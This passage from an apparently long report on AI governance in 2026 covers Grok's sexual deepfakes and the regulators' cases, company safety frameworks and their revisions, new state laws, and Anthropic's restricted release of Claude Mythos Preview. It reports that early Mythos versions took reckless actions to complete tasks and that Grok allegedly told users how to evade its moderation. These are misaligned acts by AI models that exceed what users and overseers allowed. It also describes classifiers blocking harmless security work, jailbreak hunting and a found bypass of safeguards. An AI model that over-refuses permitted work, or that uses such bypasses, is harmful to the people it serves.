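The delay probably had more to do with how the company saw the images than with when it learned of them. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk laughed at the trend at first and praised the growth in X's user numbers. The antisemitic posts had made the product look bad to almost everyone, but the people who requested the images got what they wanted. As with GPT-4o's flattery, the usual measures of a product's success would have looked good. Many of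 the people harmed did not use Grok, and they might learn that a stranger had altered their photo only when someone else showed them the result.

Fixing the editor also did not remove the images it had already made. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X. Some remained accessible at other addresses even after X had removed the original posts, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*. Anyone could have saved copies in the meantime, and no later version of Grok can retrieve them. In a lawsuit over sexual images, three teenagers in Tennessee allege that abusers made some of the images from one girl's yearbook and homecoming photos and spread them online.

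### Who is responsible

In January X warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. In July 2026 xAI sued a user whom it accused of making child abuse images with Grok. When Virginia and Oregon sued that November, the company replied that such people had deliberately broken its rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections.

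Users who make such images are certainly to blame, but the company's account is hard to reconcile with Vergnolle's description of an editor that needed only a picture and a few words, or with nearly 200,000 requests at the peak. xAI also cooperated poorly with child protection authorities. It sends reports of abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, but according to Harrison Dupré, the centre has said that more than 90 percent of those reports lacked the information needed to act on them.

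Virginia and Oregon allege that executives removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product" while assuring the public that strong protections were in place. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. If the states are right about the motive, xAI behaved much like the players in the race experiment described earlier, who took more risks when they were behind. Both cases are at an early stage, and neither state has proved its allegations.

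### Regulators are slower still

Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, and both banned Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January. It can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 14 October Ofcom announced that it was now deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had also found that some people could view pornography on X without proving their age. X has since changed its age checks, so the rest of the case concerns illegal content and the handling of complaints.

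The European Commission also opened a case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X or closely tied to it, so European law already required X to assess its risks.

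Two data protection regulators are examining whether the companies misused personal data. Britain's ICO (2026) opened investigations of X and xAI on 3 February, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into X on 17 February. The Irish regulator can fine a company up to 4 percent of its global turnover, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*. Neither regulator had announced an outcome by early December.

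In France the matter is under criminal investigation. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February as part of the investigation, which also covers Holocaust denial by Grok, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

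### What changed in 2026

The company has changed its practice somewhat under this pressure. Grok has more restrictions on images of real people than at the start of January, X has fixed the age checks that Ofcom criticised, and the company's public tone is far more serious. SpaceX also had to tell investors in its stock market listing documents about the legal risks connected with Grok, which it put at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

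The repairs remain incomplete. In June 2026 *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. The News International, citing Reuters, describes tests in which Grok produced sexualised pictures even after users said the people shown had not consented. Virginia and Oregon allege that Grok can still make such images and tells users how to evade its moderation.

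An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule and thinks it should first enforce the rules that already applied when X launched the editor.

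## Company safety frameworks: promises to hold a model back, and their revision

xAI had been releasing models for more than a year before it drafted a safety framework in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs in 2023, and each promised to stop work on a model, or keep it from the public, if it could not make the model safe enough. Both companies have since made that promise depend partly on what their competitors do.

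### How the brake is meant to work

A company adopts a safety framework before it has a finished model and a launch date to defend. It commits to go no further with a model that tests show has crossed a capability threshold until the matching protections exist. The launch is supposed to wait for the tests, the opposite of what happened with GPT-4o.

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 protections were enough for the chatbots of the time. A model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological or chemical weapon would need ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security against theft of the model's weights and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. As late as May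 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

A model in training keeps improving between tests, so the policy also needed a safety margin. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which is the computing power spent on training, adjusted for better algorithms. It would test a model each time effective compute had grown fourfold, and it wanted each test to show that the model would stay below the threshold even with six times as much. Since the next test would come at four times, the company could expect to notice a model nearing the threshold before it got there.

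Anthropic could not measure the margin in practice. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses in the policy's first year. The tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one round of testing finished three days late. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed margin. It also allowed six months between rounds instead of three, because three months had left teams too little time for thorough work.

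Under its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four fields: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. After safeguards such as refusals and classifiers were in place, OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if every rating was high or lower. For example, if a model still rated high for weapons, OpenAI could keep working on it but could not release it.

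The companies apply these rules to themselves. According to OpenAI (2025), a committee of its board can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

### What the promises achieved in biology

The frameworks' clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest models had reached the weapons threshold and switched on ASL-3 protections. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build increasingly accurate classifiers at a reasonable cost to the business. OpenAI announced similar precautions a month later, as its models approached its biology threshold.

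But Anthropic also relaxed the standard in the same month it had to meet it. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, no longer required security against any sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people getting round the filters, so a few employees able to steal the weights made little difference. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can relax a standard that only it enforces.

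Anthropic's best-known act of restraint was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. The policy did not require this decision, according to the company's *System Card* (2026).

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its framework on 15 April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI gives this definition in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*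 (2026), where it also announced that it was pausing some internal work on its model Astra.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, which drew criticism from people worried about disinformation. In a more fundamental change, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (Fortune, 2025). Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, responded that a race to the bottom was speeding up.

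OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to the clause. The company promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. It also had to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, a limit The Decoder also noted.

That last condition is hard to apply. If a rival sells an unfiltered model that gives good advice on making weapons, OpenAI's filters stop few determined attackers, because they can use the rival's model. But if OpenAI then removes its filters and a regulator shuts down the rival, attackers can still use OpenAI's model. Judging gpt-oss by the risk it added raised the same problem.

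Anthropic had made a similar change earlier. Its original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless and clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the October 2024 version went much further. It allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, and most people continued to believe that the promise to pause was unconditional.

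### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, made the condition, previously in a footnote, central to the policy. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
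| Pausing when protections are inadequate | Promised, with the footnote's exception | Promised only in certain competitive situations |
| Security against theft by states | Planned for higher safety levels | Recommended to the industry |
| A full safety argument once AI can automate much of AI research | Promised | Recommended to the industry |
| Assessment of overall risk | No regular public report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

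Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then wait until its protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

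Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore wrote of its recommendations to the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

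According to Williams and Freund, researchers at the governance think tank GovAI, the old policy began with strong protections and let Anthropic weaken them if rivals did not keep up. The new one begins with weaker protections and adds stronger ones if rivals adopt them or Anthropic is well ahead. They worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a worrying report will not cause the outcry that breaking a promise to pause would have. Other companies copied Anthropic's framework and may now weaken their own commitments as Anthropic did, without adopting the new reports.

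They nevertheless took a cautiously favourable view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. The old promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a halt. These are good points, but they also suggest that Anthropic could have promised more than it did. Williams and Freund propose minimum staffing for safety work and board approval before it releases models above a certain level, neither of which depends on what OpenAI does.

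Anthropic's own history is another reason for doubt. The company says its old requirements worked as a "forcing function" that got the ASL-3 classifiers built. It has replaced them with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. Early results are encouraging, though Anthropic both chooses the goals and grades the results. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule.

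### Risk reports instead of fixed levels

The safety levels depended on tests that could establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing did not prove that the risk was high either, because a model that can answer questions about a virus may not be able to help someone produce one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the result was ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

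Protections for the higher levels were a separate problem, because stopping the most capable state hackers requires security that the research organisation RAND has described as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It decided to stop prescribing lists of controls for future models and instead ask what argument a developer should be able to make for their safety.

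A Risk Report is meant to contain that argument. It covers released models and the riskiest internal ones, describes their abilities and protections, estimates the remaining danger, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. If the explanation relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

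The reports reveal more than a list of levels did, but they do less to hold a model back. They are published at regular intervals rather than with each release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but for an internal model it has up to 30 days after deciding that the risks are significantly higher, and staff may have been using the model throughout. Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions.

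Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, and version 3.2 allowed the trust to demand an outside review. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and version 3.4 rewrote the one for automated research. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

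### A threshold reached by forecast

Until February 2026, Anthropic's first threshold for automated research was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher. On 10 February, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. However, Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models without waiting for them to cross the original threshold.

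The remaining threshold requires AI either to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to double the pace of progress, achieving in one year what would normally take two. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. Since July, the new pace must be twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three earlier generations of models. Automation must plausibly explain much of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

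In August Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which reviewed an unredacted version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, and the difference is far too small to separate a safe company from a dangerous one. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

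On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy reasonably allows this, since a speed-up can be measured only after the research that caused it. But Anthropic has redacted some of its forecasts, so outsiders cannot check the judgement.

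Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan calls for unusually ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models tend to behave, and records of all critical development work, which AI can search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Its promises to delay still apply only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are demonstrably safe.

### Google's late model card

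Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro tested a simpler promise, to tell the public about safety work. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess their models' risks, to be open about how they did so, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

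Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google said that this version was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April, which critics found short on detail, and a fuller one at the end of the month.

In August, *Time* reported, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories argued that calling a model experimental did not excuse the company when the public could already use it. Google answered that it was honouring its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI and other outside testers.

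The dispute is hard to settle because the Seoul text includes a commitment to openness but no deadline for each model. Google may have done all the testing it described, but people used the model for three weeks without being able to read about it. The only consequence was a critical letter five months after the release.

### What the law adds

Governments have since turned part of these promises into law. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the American state laws, and The Next Web has reported on the European Commission's new powers.

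| Law | In force | What large developers must do | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | No, it requires disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No, it requires disclosure |
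| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No, it requires disclosure and audits |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, cooperate with the Commission's evaluations | Yes, the Commission can restrict access to the European market |

Google's delay would probably have violated California's law, which requires a developer to publish its report by the time it releases the model. The law also lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. That gives a written promise some legal force, but it also encourages companies to promise little.

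Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework covering California's law and the EU's. Anthropic can therefore keep revising its more ambitious voluntary policy without necessarily changing its legal obligations.

The European power is the only one of the four that can keep a model off the market against its developer's will. It does not require a company to get a licence before launch, so officials would have to identify a danger and act quickly to prevent a release. It also applies only in Europe, so a company could go on selling the model elsewhere.

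### Whether one company can brake alone

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone has some historical support, since Google was cautious about chatbots only until ChatGPT made that caution look like a competitive disadvantage. But when Anthropic gave up its broader promise, it conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It had found the ASL-3 protections manageable, and it withdrew the promise before finding out how burdensome stricter protections would be.

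Anthropic's new commitments follow the logic of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which only a team far ahead can take full safety precautions without losing its lead. Anthropic promises to wait when it is far ahead or when all its serious rivals are demonstrably safe. In a close race with one careless rival, where the model predicts some of the greatest danger, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. This weaker promise is likely to apply often. If each of five rivals independently had an 80 percent chance of being demonstrably safe, the chance that all five were would be only about one in three.

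Anthropic slowed down soon after announcing that it had met its research threshold. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors plainly did not treat the short delay as a disaster, but one morning's trading is poor evidence of what a long delay would cost.

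Amodei also thinks a company can change its rivals' behaviour by going first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking recruits who had joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted safety frameworks, which supports him to a degree. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic must stay near the front for this to work well, which pushes its rivals to build more powerful models as well as to copy its precautions. He argues that this trade-off is not worth making if the precautions are inadequate.

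Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait, which suggests how far it thinks it can go alone.

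## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given first to defenders

In early 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it made its own staff wait for a new model. Before allowing wide internal use of an early version, it spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's computer systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

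Anthropic did not find every problem in one day. It discovered problems in its own safety processes after staff had started using the model, and early versions occasionally took reckless actions to complete a task. The company considered the final version its best-behaved model so far, but warned that its rare misbehaviour could be very concerning because the model was so capable.

Anthropic kept the model from the public mainly because of its skill at hacking. In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's own developers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The same skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Selected organisations that maintain important software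 could use it, but only for cybersecurity.

One of the flaws had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers had fixed both before Anthropic described them.

### A restriction the policy did not require

Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict the model. Under the policy, it had judged the risk of catastrophe to be low from chemical and biological weapons, from a model acting against its developers' wishes, and from automated AI research. The system card had a chapter on hacking, but the policy, unlike OpenAI's framework, had no threshold that obliged the company to hold back a model that was too good at it.

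The decision therefore shows that a company can be more careful than its rules require, but it is not evidence that the rules worked, because they did not cover the most worrying ability of the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0. The restriction was voluntary, so Anthropic could also lift it when it chose. Anthropic said it would need far stronger safeguards first, but did not define how strong.

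### Who got the model

Anthropic set out the terms in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could scan both their own code and open-source code.

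Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so partners could begin without paying. After that, the model would cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million, because it valued them at its own prices, and in June it charged 60 percent less for the model's successor. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security, and promised a public report within 90 days.

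On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join once they met its security requirements. Many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

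### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in a post also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within about six weeks, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Some signs are encouraging. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. But companies often fix their own software quietly, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project.

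Finding a flaw in open-source software is only the first step in fixing it. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Someone then had to check whether a fix already existed and write a detailed report for the maintainers, who had to design and publish a fix.

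Maintainers could not keep up with Anthropic's reports, and some asked it to send them more slowly. They had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. The totals for flaws of every severity come from Anthropic's public dashboard. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quoted the dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
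|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

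In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time was still left. Anthropic also misses some repairs because maintainers do not always announce them. Finally, it admitted that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. By November, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, nearly 1,000 would still have had no known repair.

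Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher count on 9 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with the 217 marked as fixed, or 0.6 percent. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers and to Anthropic, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the 37,966 findings to anyone. The 217 also came from a public list that covers about a fifth of the findings. Cornelißen checked the figures and concluded that VulnCheck's criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading.

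Garrity's claim about the trend is better supported. His September count, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), was 26,153 findings and 202 fixes, so in two months Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total and 15 fixes to its list.

Repairs went faster where companies could fix their own code. In May, Anthropic reported that businesses had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, which then ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model weaker than Mythos Preview. This was over 20 times the number of open-source patches known at the time, which depended on volunteers acting on reports of flaws found with Mythos Preview.

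Anthropic has since put more effort into repairs. In August it promised $35 million in credits to groups that patch open-source software, according to its post *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it introduced a free scanner that sends maintainers a proposed fix with each report, as Gooding (2026) describes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. VulnCheck objects that maintainers must still check whether each reported flaw is real. It reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

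### One model in two forms

In May Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. On 2 June it said again that it had not yet developed them. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic said it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were now robust enough. They may well have been, but a reader of the 2 June statement would not have expected a launch a week later.

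Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released that day to Glasswing partners, but the two handle sensitive requests differently. Classifiers examine each exchange with Fable. If they detect a request related to hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on Fable's answers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic removed the hacking safeguards for the partners and planned to let selected biologists use the model without the biology safeguards.

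This arrangement let Anthropic sell the model's writing, coding and research skills to the public without giving everyone its hacking skills. But it also made the safeguards matter more. The public had no access to the model under Glasswing, whereas now only the classifiers kept people from using the abilities that had worried Anthropic in April.

Anthropic had tested them by having outside hackers compete for rewards. In more than 1,000 hours, the hackers found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expected that people would eventually find such tricks and hoped to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. It therefore began keeping the data of Fable and Mythos users, including business customers, for 30 days.

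### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but this average doesn't show how often they interrupted the people most affected. If 4 in 100 sessions concerned computer security and the classifiers interrupted all of these and no others, the average would be 4 percent, yet a security professional would never get an answer from Fable. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, had roughly this experience. He told the magazine CSO, in a report reproduced on longform.social, that Fable passed his routine defensive tasks to the older model in his first tests.

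Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first, but that the company had wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could. Anthropic reduced these interruptions in September with Fable 5.1. Medical and biology questions would trigger 85 percent fewer interventions, and some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1 still blocked some harmless work, and that its safeguards were more likely to intervene than those of the less capable Opus 5.

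The safeguards have little effect on people doing other kinds of work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the difference to the safeguards.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Three days after the launch, the US government banned foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern.

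The concern came from Amazon researchers, who reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, which weaker models on the market could also do. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable back the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

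Because of the dispute, legitimate users lost the model for 19 days, and the new classifier that Anthropic trained in response flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Defenders who had moved to Mythos 5 also lost access, which is a risk of relying on a hosted model that can easily be withdrawn overnight. Some American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of the other partners, including those abroad.

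### Three levels of access

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the combined programme's three tiers in detail.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
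| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, and building the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and payments between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

A freelance researcher applying for the first tier shows an identity document and describes their work. A company applying for the second also needs proof of its expertise, background checks on its staff and tighter control of its computers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the third tier, although existing Glasswing members move into it without a new review for current models. All tiers prohibit extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

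The tiers apply to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models as well as to Mythos. On one of the company's hacking tests, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. Restricting only Mythos no longer made sense once a mainstream model had overtaken it, so Anthropic began to restrict hacking capabilities in all its strongest models.

Approved users still face obstacles. Anthropic warns that its models may refuse some permitted work, and that demand has pushed reviews for Red Team Access beyond two weeks. It also generally requires members to let it keep their data for monitoring. However, Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview.

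### Whether the warning was marketing

Anthropic sold the technology it was warning about, and announcing that a model was too good at hacking to release also advertised the power of that technology to banks and governments. Critics quickly recalled GPT-2. VulnCheck recounted in June that Garrity had found it odd that Anthropic claimed thousands of serious flaws at launch but publicly named only one CVE, an entry in the standard catalogue of known flaws.

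Anthropic had a legitimate reason to name so few flaws, because publishing details of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a text. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the code from them and confirm that the company already had them in April.

The best answer to the charge is evidence from other organisations. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. Mozilla made 271 fixes with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had made with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox. The security firms confirmed that about nine in ten of the serious open-source findings they checked were real. OpenAI had no comparable evidence when it withheld GPT-2, whose supposed dangers were mostly predictions.

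Some of the model's severity ratings were too high, and the checkers agreed with its ratings in only 62 percent of cases. By November VulnCheck could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had used. The number may be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time, or because the flaws were never very useful to attackers.

It is also unclear how much revenue Anthropic gave up by keeping its best model off the general market for nine weeks. When it launched Fable 5, it warned that demand might exceed its capacity and planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, so a full public launch in April might have been difficult anyway. The warning was both well founded and good publicity, and nothing public shows which mattered more to the people who made the decision.

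### Favoured companies

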